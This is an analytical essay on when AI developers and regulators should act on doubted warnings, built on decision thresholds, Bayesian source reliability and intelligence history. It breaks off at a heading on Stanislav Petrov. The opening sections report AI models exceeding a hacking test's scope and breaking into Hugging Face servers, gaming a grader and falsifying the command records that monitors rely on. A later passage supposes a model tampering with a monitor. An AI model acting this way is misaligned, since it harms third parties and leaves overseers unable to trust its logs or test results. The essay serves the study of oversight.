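# Whether AI developers and regulators act on warnings they distrust

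## What it means to distrust a warning

AI developers and regulators regularly receive warnings they have reason to doubt. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report on the events of that summer, staff traced the activity to a test of its own models' hacking skills and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, models taking the same kind of test broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

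A warning is a report, test result or alarm that, if true, calls for a protective step. Recipients sometimes fail to act on a warning because they do not believe its source, but they also sometimes fail to act on one they fully believe. In the latter case, a more trustworthy source would have made no difference.

Developers receive warnings from their own tests, monitoring tools and staff, and from outsiders. Evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test other organisations' models and both receive and send warnings. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test. Regulators and other public authorities have less direct knowledge of the facts and often get involved after the event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before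 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by late August the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

The leading developers try to decide in advance which findings would matter most by setting danger thresholds. These are levels of capability, in hacking or biology for instance, at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. An internal group of safety leaders assesses the company's models and their safeguards and advises its leadership. A test result that puts a model over a threshold can therefore delay a product, so everyone involved has a reason to ask how good the test was.

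### Four grounds of distrust

Source reliability is how often a source's warnings turn out to be right, leaving aside the current one. Credibility is how likely a particular warning is to be true, given everything else the recipient knows. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast has low reliability, but its alarm is credible if the residents can see smoke under the cellar door.

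Distrust is doubt about the source, and it can rest on four different grounds.

The source of a warning may lack the competence to judge the evidence. A user might send a developer a chat log in which a model describes a plan to escape, but be unable to tell whether it is a real danger sign or fiction that the model wrote because of the user's own prompt.

The source of a warning may be dishonest or have a motive to mislead, as a developer will suspect when a competitor announces that the developer's model is dangerous. A company that reports its own model's misconduct has little to gain by inventing it but may gain by leaving things out. Automated alarms have no motives, but the systems being monitored can falsify the records the alarms rely on. METR found such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after the Hugging Face break-in, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens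 OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The entries misrepresented which commands the models had run. METR described the falsification as small-scale.

The source of a warning may lack access to the facts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, and Senator Josh Hawley later objected that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in most of the attack. Outsiders whom the developer has not invited see less. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can learn a good deal from conversations that users publish, but cannot see much of the most telling evidence, such as a developer's internal logs.

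Finally, a measurement may be invalid even though the people who made it are able, honest and well placed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a problem in ExploitGym, the hacking test that the models were taking. A model passes a task by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a piece of software. Most of the models had got the flag by cheating, with the help of code published online, and OpenAI's grading program did not check whether they had exploited the intended weakness. A high score could therefore overstate a model's skill at the task, though the models had needed some hacking skill to get online. A measurement can also understate the danger, for instance when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

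The reason for distrusting a warning determines what would help. An expert can reread the user's chat log, and engineers can repair a faulty grader and rerun the test. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter article for investigators, contrasts a reliable source who lacks direct access and is sincere but wrong with a well-placed source who wants to deceive. More access would improve the first source's reports but not the second's, so the recipient would have to look for evidence elsewhere if the source were deceptive.

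### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have dealt with doubtful sources for much longer than AI companies have, and many of them give every report two grades, a letter for the source and a number for the information. The system is named after the British Admiralty, whose intelligence division developed it during the Second World War. NATO and the US Army later adopted it.

The letters run from A (completely reliable) through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (not usually reliable) to E (unreliable). The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtfully true) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement. Probably true information from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet,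 1975) explains the letter as an estimate of how often the source's reports turn out to be true. The number, which the Army called "accuracy", is the probability that the reported fact is true given all other available information.

*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes in its version of the code that an F source has no reporting history and is not necessarily untrustworthy. F is nonetheless easily misread as the bottom of the scale. Many sources of AI warnings belong in this category, such as a test written last month, a newly installed monitor, or an employee who has never complained before. Treating them all as E would mean dismissing them because they are new.

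The two grades rate different things, so an unreliable source can make a report that is probably true. Suppose a former contractor who has made three false accusations writes to a developer that anyone can read its internal messages at a certain web address. The contractor would be graded E. But staff can open the page, and if the messages are there, the report is graded 1, whatever the contractor's record or motives. A reliable source can also make an improbable report. A monitor that has never been wrong might report that a model has copied itself to a machine that engineers know has been unplugged for a month. That report would be graded A5, and somebody should still find out what the monitor detected.

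In practice graders seldom give a report a letter and number that don't match. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of an Army field exercise, in which 87% of the rated reports carried matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%. Some agreement is expected, since good sources send more true reports. But when the grades agree this closely, the number adds almost nothing to the letter, and a reader who treats them as separate evidence will count the source's reputation twice.

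Samet's subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. About a quarter treated the two grades as independent, as the Army's manual required, and the rest treated them as closely linked. When the captains estimated whether a report was true, they nonetheless gave the number much more weight than the letter. Each captain was fairly consistent in the probability he gave a particular label, but the captains differed widely from one another. Training may not solve the problem. Samet also cites a follow-up by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course departed from the school's answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information, and a step-by-step decision chart did not help. These were army officers half a century ago, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to the on-call staff of an AI company.

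Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. A decision-maker ultimately needs that figure, but it hides where the doubt comes from, and the letter already hides much of this. In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security*, a low letter can reflect doubts about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency, while *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) treats the letter as a measure of the officer's trust in the source's honesty. A D might therefore mean that the source is dishonest, or that the source is honest but incompetent. Neither scheme separately records whether the source had access to the facts or whether a test was valid. An AI developer that borrowed the code would do well to write the reason for distrust next to the letter.

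### Believing a warning and acting on it

A grade expresses a belief about a warning but doesn't settle what to do about it. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short guide to the field, Cynthia Grabo singles out two things as crucial: how analysts interpret the evidence, and what anyone then does with it. People can believe a warning without acting on it, or act on one they doubt. On 27 June OpenAI's responders confirmed that the activity behind the alarm was real, but the test continued. Under a rule OpenAI has adopted since the break-in, on-call teams that receive the most severe alerts from its new monitors are expected to pause the activity, even if they think the alert is probably mistaken, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false.

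Acting on a warning can mean several things. Recording it takes the least effort and lets a later reader connect it with others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, does this for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. An organisation can also investigate, which takes staff time. OpenAI did this on 27 June but went no further. An organisation can also notify others whom the danger concerns, as OpenAI did on 6 July when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's models had found and exploited in one of JFrog's products.

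Other steps go further than these and interfere with the work itself. Restricting lets the activity continue under tighter limits, as when OpenAI removed a shared password from new research jobs in early July. Pausing stops the activity for a time. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that OpenAI halted the reinforcement learning of new models (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after the break-in. Withdrawing takes a model out of use altogether. OpenAI did something close to this when it quarantined the research model that had driven the attack.

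The order is rough, since pausing one test for an hour may be less disruptive than telling customers about a flaw. Still, the responses at one end of the range are much more disruptive than those at the other, so how far distrust excuses inaction depends on the response. A developer that doubts a warning may reasonably refuse to withdraw a model, but doubt is a poor reason to refuse to investigate, because investigating is how the developer would find out whether the doubt is justified.

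### Whether distrust explains inaction

Distrust explains why an organisation did nothing about a warning if the same content from a source it trusted would have changed its decision. Critics often infer distrust from the inaction itself, but if a trusted source would have made no difference, the reason was something else, perhaps the cost of acting, a deadline, or a belief that the danger was small. The content has to stay the same in the comparison, because a trusted source who also brings new evidence is giving a different warning.

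A developer may fail to act on a warning because of a deadline rather than because it distrusts the warning. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes any security report or concern seriously.

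The company's answer about the release date did not dispute the facts or the employees' judgement or motives. It would have applied equally if the company's own head of security had sent the same emails. On this evidence, the deadline explains the company's response better than distrust does, and the employees would probably have gained little from being more widely trusted.

That conclusion is only probable, because people don't always give their real reasons. An executive who thinks that two employees are alarmists may find it more tactful to mention the schedule. Others ask for stronger proof because it is a respectable way to turn down something expensive. The recipients' later actions are better evidence than their written replies. The executives could have found out fairly easily whether anyone was monitoring the models. Distrust is the likelier explanation if they checked and were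 unconvinced, and the deadline is likelier if they never checked.

The test gives a clearer answer for the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI's own responders had confirmed the activity, so the company had heard the same thing from people it trusted, and the run still continued. Distrust of the monitoring tool cannot explain why it continued, but the staff's view of how dangerous the activity was might.

People often refuse to act on a warning both because they distrust it and because the action would be disruptive. A manager might pause a test for an hour after a warning from an unproven monitor but refuse to cancel a product launch over the same warning. The refusal counts as distrust, since the manager would have cancelled the launch if the monitor had been proven. But disruption also explains it, since the manager would have taken a minor step. In such a case, the question is how much trust a step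 that disruptive requires.

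## How much trust in a source is needed before acting

The more burdensome a protective step is relative to the loss it prevents, the more a recipient must trust the source before taking it. Meteorologists have a simple rule for how likely bad weather must be before a precaution is worthwhile, and the same rule works for warnings about AI. To apply it, the recipient must estimate how much a doubtful warning raises the probability of danger.

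### The action threshold

Suppose a step costs C and averts a loss L if the danger is real. Anyone who takes the step pays C whether or not there is any danger. Anyone who does nothing loses L with probability p, an average loss of pL. The step is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. Following the rule minimizes a user's total expense over a long series of decisions, though any one of them may turn out badly.

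In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour running up a hill, they lose $60 of work at $10 an hour. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The threshold is $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above that. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false alarms, and the villagers would still be right to run.

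L is the loss that a particular step averts, which may be less than the whole loss, so each step has its own threshold. Suppose a developer is testing a model that could do 10 units of damage. A pause costs 1 unit and averts all the damage, so its threshold is 10%. An investigation costs only 0.15, but it might miss the danger or find it too late, so on average it averts 5 units. Its threshold is 3%. (The figures are invented, and a unit could be a million dollars or a week's delay.)

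These thresholds compare each step with doing nothing. If a developer could take only one of the two steps, pausing would become better than investigating once the chance of danger passed 17%. Usually it can investigate first and pause later.

### A source of unknown reliability

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann model a source whose reliability the recipient does not know. With probability r, the source warns if and only if there is danger. Otherwise it warns at random, with probability a, whether or not there is danger. The recipient's trust in the source is measured by r. Bovens and Hartmann had already applied the model to scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

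If the danger is real, a truth-tracking source will certainly warn and a random one may do so by luck, so the probability of a warning is r + a(1 − r). If there is no danger, only a random source can warn, and the probability is a(1 − r). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))

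To update on the warning, the recipient multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio.

Suppose the danger has a prior probability of 2%, and r and a are both 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. The effect is easier to see in 1,000 imaginary cases, 20 of them dangerous:

| | Source tracks the truth | Source warns at random |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 10 cases, 10 warnings | 10 cases, 5 warnings |
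| No danger | 490 cases, no warnings | 490 cases, 245 warnings |

The sources give 260 warnings. The danger is real in 15 of them, so one warning raises the probability of danger from 2% to 5.8%. Only 10 of the warnings come from a source that tracks the truth, so the recipient's trust in the source falls from 50% to 3.8%.

The warning lowers trust in its source because a truth-tracking source warns in only 2% of cases, while a random one warns in 50%. In general, trust falls when the danger is less probable than a random warning and rises when it is more probable. Suppose the warning comes from an employee who would raise a groundless alarm in only 1% of cases, even if her judgement were poor. If the other figures are unchanged, her warning raises both the probability of danger and the trust in her to about 67%. How readily a source would warn without cause can therefore matter as much as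 how likely it is to be reliable.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points to an exception for reports that are improbable only because they are specific, as when a witness names the winning number in a fair lottery. Any particular number was unlikely to win, but a careless witness was equally unlikely to name that one, so the report does not lower the witness's credibility. Similarly, if a monitor reports that a model contacted one particular server out of millions, naming the server does not make the report more suspect.

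McGrew also notes that testimony can strongly support a claim even while it lowers the witness's credibility, and that agreement between independent witnesses can restore some of that credibility. A recipient can easily overlook the first point by lowering trust in the source to 3.8% and then reassessing the same warning at that level, which puts the danger at only 2.2%. This counts the warning's improbability twice, because the 5.8% figure already allows for it.

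Some evidence suggests that people lower their trust in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of imaginary sources before and after hearing them make a claim. Unexpected claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from a different pool, the estimated fall was only 0.2 points, too small and uncertain to confirm the effect.

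Bovens and Hartmann's basic model assumes that a source's reliability does not depend on whether the danger is real. A dangerous AI model that can tamper with a monitor breaks this assumption. If it could always make the monitor sound at random, an alarm would raise the probability of danger to only 3.9%. Silence would also be less reassuring, lowering the probability to 1.3%, compared with 0.7% if the AI model could not tamper.

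### What one warning justifies

At 5.8%, the danger is above the 3% threshold for an investigation but below the 10% threshold for a pause, so the developer should investigate and let the test continue. Over the 260 warnings, investigating every time would cost 39 units and avert 75 in losses, while pausing every time would cost 260 and avert 150.

The calculation can also be run backwards to find how much trust each step requires. Raising the danger from 2% to 3% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and raising it to 10% takes a ratio of about 5.4. The trust needed to reach these ratios depends on how often an unreliable source would warn:

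| Chance that an unreliable source warns (a) | Trust needed to investigate | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 69% |
| 90% | 32% | 80% |

A developer can therefore think a source is probably unreliable and still have good reason to investigate its warning. It might even have reason to pause, if the source rarely raises false alarms or little would be lost by pausing. Stopping one test for an hour might mean a loss of 0.05 units, which would put the threshold at 0.5% if the pause averted the full loss of 10. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after the most severe alerts is reasonable by this calculation.

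Sometimes even complete trust in a source would not be enough to justify acting on its warning. Many warnings report a sign of danger rather than the danger itself, and Bovens and Hartmann treat the sign as a separate step between the danger and the report. Suppose a monitor reports unusual network activity, which occurs in three quarters of dangerous cases and a quarter of safe ones. A report from a half-trusted monitor then raises the probability of danger from 2% to 3.3%, barely enough for an investigation. Complete trust in the monitor would raise it only to 5.8%, still too little for a pause. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem with the activity they confirmed on 27 June.

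Distrust also weakens rare alarms more than common ones. Someone who fully trusts a test's published error rates needs only the ratio between them to interpret an alarm. An alarm that sounds in 75% of dangerous cases and 25% of safe ones is then as informative as one that sounds in 0.75% and 0.25%. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, treat this indifference to rarity as the behaviour that marks complete trust. Suppose instead that the recipient sees a 10% chance that the test is broken and sounds half the time regardless of danger. The common alarm raises the recipient's estimate of the probability of danger from 2% to 5.1%, but the rare one raises it only to 2.2%, because a fault is the most likely explanation when it sounds. A developer that designs an alarm to sound only in extreme cases should therefore take particular care to show that it works.

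### A source that may be lying

Bovens and Hartmann model an unreliable source as careless rather than dishonest. A careless source's warning may be worthless, but it is never a reason to think the danger less likely, as a liar's warning can be.

A competitor might call a developer's model dangerous whatever the facts. Its warning is then equally likely with or without the danger, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of danger stays at 2%. If a source warned only when there was no danger, the ratio would be zero and a warning would prove that the danger was absent. Few sources are that consistent, but a saboteur who wants to waste the staff's time might warn in 30% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones. A warning from the saboteur would lower the probability of danger from 2% to about 1%.

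People may be too quick to treat a source's word as evidence for the opposite. In another experiment by Collins and colleagues, people rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning its source. When the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict giving advice about coughs, the ratings fell by about 0.7 points out of 10, and by about 1.7 in a repeat of the experiment. Participants seem to have counted the source's word against the claim. But they rated how convincing the claim was, not how probable, so some may only have meant that the addict's word was a poor argument for it. A developer that lowers its estimate of a danger because a disliked critic warned of it needs some reason to think that the critic is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

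Most people with a motive to mislead still share some interests with the recipient. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different response. In equilibrium, when neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. If the two sides settle on the equilibrium with the most detailed reports, the receiver does better, on average, the more similar their preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist but supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

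A simple case shows why the ranges appear. Suppose the severity of a problem is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A manager wants the response to match the severity, and an employee always wants it 10 points stronger. If the employee gave exact figures, she would be tempted to add 10. The manager would learn to subtract 10, she would add more, and her figures would soon be meaningless.

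But she can credibly say whether the severity is above or below 30. The manager then sets the response at the middle of the range she reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". At a severity of exactly 30, she wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. She prefers the weaker response when the severity is below 30 and the stronger one when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. If she always wanted a response at least 25 points above the severity, no dividing line would remove her reason to lie, and her warnings would carry no information.

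A manager who ignores an employee because she tends to exaggerate is therefore discarding information, unless her preferences are very far from his. The competitor who wants the developer to stop in every case has preferences that far from the developer's. The model assumes the manager knows how much extra caution the employee wants, but in practice he would have to guess.

The model also assumes that the manager cannot check what she says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The former contractor who sent a developer a web address made a verifiable claim, and he would have had little to gain from inventing it.

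### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows that the prior probability of danger is 2%, or that a new monitor has an even chance of working, which is a serious objection to the precise figures. But a recipient only needs to know whether the probability of danger is above the threshold for acting. With r and a at 50%, a warning justifies the investigation if the prior is above about 1%, and the pause if it is above about 3.6%. Colleagues who disagree over whether the prior is 1.5% or 3% can therefore still agree to investigate. Some of the inputs can also be measured. For example, engineers can directly estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio by counting how often a monitor sounds during activity they know to be harmless.

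If the plausible range spans a threshold, the recipient can choose the more cautious action. Carter describes a version of the rule for operators who could not survive a run of losses. It uses confidence limits to allow for error in the forecast, so the operators protect themselves more often. Carter tested it on five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling at Seattle in 1965 and 1966, using estimated costs for aircraft landings and take-offs. The ordinary rule cost 10.3% of the losses that protection could have prevented, and the cautious version cost 11.2%, a fairly small increase.

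Weather forecasters, however, can check their work. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, describes users who assess whether forecasts were valuable after a season of using them. A developer worried about something that has happened once or never has no such record, and its confidence limits would be guesses. For these dangers, the calculation mainly helps colleagues see which of their assumptions they disagree about.

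Some losses, such as deaths or a collapse of public trust, also have no obvious price, but the rule only requires comparing the loss with the drawbacks of the step that would prevent it. When the chance of danger is 5.8%, a step is worth taking if the loss it prevents is more than about 17 times as bad as the step's drawbacks. A manager who cannot put a figure on a death may still be sure that several deaths are more than 17 times as bad as a week's delay. A manager who refuses to compare them and lets the test continue is acting as if the deaths were less than 17 times as bad as the delay.

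It is harder to say whose losses count. The villagers who had to run up the hill also owned the sheep. A developer pays for a pause, but other people may suffer most of the damage if it does not pause. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss in the example, its own threshold would rise to 30% for the investigation and 100% for the pause. It would take neither step at 5.8%. A regulator that counted the whole loss would still want the investigation, so the two could disagree about what to do even if they trusted the source equally.

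The rule might also seem to give control to anyone willing to name a large enough loss. Suppose an anonymous emailer claims that a model will cause 10 million units of damage unless the developer pauses. The threshold for the pause falls to one in 10 million, and hardly anyone could be that sure the claim is false. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

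The best reply is that the developer should estimate L from what it knows about the model, not from the sender's figure. The sender can name a large number as easily as a small one, and someone who wanted to force a pause would name a large one whether or not it was true. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, the number therefore carries no information, and the developer should treat the email as if the sender had written only that the model was dangerous. Giving in would also encourage others to write similar emails, so the harm would extend beyond a single pause.

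This reply does not help a developer that already believes the loss could be enormous. If it estimates the possible damage at 1,000 units and the loss from pausing at 1 unit, the threshold for pausing is a 0.1% probability of damage. Its prior of 2% is already far above that, so it should have paused before the email arrived, and the sender has not manipulated it.

People who act on doubtful warnings will answer many false alarms, and may eventually stop responding. In the example, 245 of the 260 investigations would find nothing. Roulston and Smith calculate how the best probability threshold for issuing warnings changes when false alarms reduce compliance. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a service that warns at 10% persuades only 10% of its audience. If protection costs very little and forecasts of every probability are equally common,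 the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings.

A developer could cite this result as a reason to ignore doubtful alarms, but the result depends heavily on how common the danger is. Roulston and Smith found that when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5%. Unlike the shepherd boy, who had no authority over the villagers, a developer can also make responding to alarms part of someone's job.

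The loss of attention still matters and is best included in C. In the example, each investigation could use up almost 0.14 units of attention, on top of the 0.15 already in C, and still be worthwhile. A developer can limit this loss by sending doubtful warnings to a few investigators and alerting everyone else only when the investigators find something.

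## Intelligence warnings from doubted sources

Officials have sometimes doubted intelligence warnings that historians later found to be true or false. The Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973 received true warnings of an attack but prepared too late. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly judged an alarm about American missiles to be false. In 2003, the United States relied on an Iraqi informant who had made up his story.

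### The German invasion of the Soviet Union

Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in 1939, but from early 1941 Soviet agents reported that Hitler was going to break it. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had access to senior German diplomats there. According to Global Village Space, in March he sent Moscow a copy of a German telegram that put the attack in mid-June, and in May he narrowed the date to between 20 and 22 June. Jesse Greenspan writes for History.com that a source in Berlin reported that Germany had definitely decided on war that year. Railway workers saw huge numbers of German soldiers moving east. Britain, which was already fighting Germany, also sent warnings.

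Stalin had several reasons to doubt the warnings of a German invasion. Monexus' *Richard Sorge, Stalin's James Bond* (2026) says he thought that Hitler was bluffing and that the warnings were British provocations meant to draw the Soviet Union into a war it could avoid. Germany had also claimed that its troops in the east were a feint against Britain. Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that Stalin knew Germany was preparing for war but kept receiving different dates for it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, counts at least fourteen specific dates.

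Stalin held back until the evening before the invasion. On 21 June a German deserter, Alfred Liskow, swam across the river Bug and told Soviet border guards that the attack would come at dawn. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* quotes Marshal Zhukov's recollection that Stalin then agreed at once to put the troops on alert, but by then it was far too late. Germany attacked the next morning, within the dates Sorge had given, and went on to encircle hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers.

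Distrust of particular sources only partly explains why Stalin dismissed warnings of a German invasion. His own ambassador in Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov, also warned that an invasion was imminent, and Stalin evidently concluded that British agents had fed Dekanozov disinformation. Since Dekanozov could not persuade him, a more trustworthy spy in Tokyo probably would not have done so either.

Stalin was right to discount what the British told him. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war and might have warned him of a German attack whether or not one was coming. But the railway workers had no such motive, and he had no good reason to discount their reports.

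### The October 1973 war

In 1973 Egypt and Syria were planning to recover land that Israel had captured six years earlier. The Middle East Institute New Delhi's *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* recounts that on 23 September King Hussein of Jordan asked for an urgent meeting with Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. He came to Israel in secret and warned her about the two countries' intentions.

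A more exact warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor. Marwan had been supplying information to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since 1969. On the night of 5 October he met Mossad's head, Zvi Zamir, in London. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the resulting warning of an attack on both fronts towards evening the following day. Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind.

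Israeli Military Intelligence believed that war was unlikely. According to Shalom (2024), its governing assumption was that Egypt could not bomb deep inside Israel and would not start a war it could not win. Earlier alarms had also come to nothing. The historian Abraham Rabinovich told The Jewish Press (2014) that Marwan had warned of war a couple of times before, and that some people took his warnings less seriously as a result.

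The false alarms also damaged the standing of people who had taken them seriously. Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues.

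On 5 October, before Marwan's message arrived, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, considered war extremely unlikely. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits Elazar with a clear approach to risk but judges that this was far from enough. Israel had called up none of the reservists its army depended on.

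Marwan's message changed that within hours. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes a meeting at 8.05 the next morning, at which Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, for a smaller one. Meir sided with Elazar on mobilisation but rejected his proposal for an immediate air strike on Syria, because Israel would need American help and could not risk looking like the aggressor. Her evidence and her trust in Marwan were the same for both decisions, but the air strike needed stronger evidence because a mistake would have been much more damaging.

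The ministers expected the attack at six in the evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon, before the reservists could reach the front. That evening Dayan explained on television why Israel had not mobilised its reserves until it was certain of war. Under the rule for action thresholds, waiting for certainty makes sense only if a needless mobilisation would be as bad as the losses it could prevent.

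People still disagree about Marwan's loyalty. Zeira claimed in his 1993 memoirs that Marwan had been a double agent. Uri Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* examines the arguments for this and finds them groundless. But in September 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation that used unpublished intelligence files and reached the opposite conclusion, according to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*. It claims that Marwan attended meetings from late August at which Sadat and the Syrian president set the date for the war, but gave Israel false dates and assured it that there would be no war. Mossad called the findings baseless.

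Marwan's last warning was true in its main point, whether or not he was a double agent. After fifty years, people still disagree about his reliability (the letter in the Admiralty code), though the attack settled the credibility of the warning (the number) in less than a day. A double agent has to send some true reports to remain believable, and one that arrives too late to be of much use does little harm to his real employer. Counting how often a source has been right would not expose such an agent, so it would help more to ask whether his true reports had arrived in time to matter.

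### Curveball

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories to evade UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the 2003 war, he claimed that there were seven production units and that three had started work. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq, reconstructed what happened next in its 2005 report.

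The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball. They said he refused to speak to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In early 2001 his handlers described him as "out of control" and could not find him. Another foreign service tended to believe much of what he said but told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. A CIA division chief recalled that, at a lunch that autumn, a German representative called Curveball crazy and said he might be making things up. The representative added that his service would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment.

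Most of these doubts were about the source himself, and his heavy drinking did not mean that his claims about a laboratory were false. But satellite images also contradicted his account, showing a wall across the route that he said the mobile units took. CIA analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite images.

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. They relied mainly on Curveball but attributed the claim to multiple sources. At a meeting in December, a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst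 as the expert on the case and played down the officer's doubts in his summary. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. The Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell about the doubts. The German officer who supervised the case later said in the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* that his service had always described the information as unproven.

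The corroboration was much weaker than it looked. Three other informants had each supplied one report about mobile laboratories. One, an asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. Another was linked to an Iraqi exile group, and American military intelligence had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it had not recalled his report, so analysts began using it again two months later, and it ended up in Powell's speech. The third was the only one who had not been discredited before the war and did not later recant.

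Other supposed confirmations would have looked much the same if Curveball had been lying. Intelligence confirmed that some buildings he described existed, but as the operations officer pointed out, this proved only that he had been there. American contractors found that his laboratory design would work, but the researcher Milton Leitenberg points out in an article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists that they had assessed the process Curveball described. A chemical engineer could have drawn up a workable design whether or not Iraq had built it, so the finding showed that he was competent but was little evidence that he was honest.

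After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no mobile laboratories. Two suspicious trailers had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen. Investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began at his office. He also claimed to have witnessed a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Two months later the agency formally declared his reports fabricated. It suspected he had lied to gain permanent asylum.

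### Stanislav Petrov

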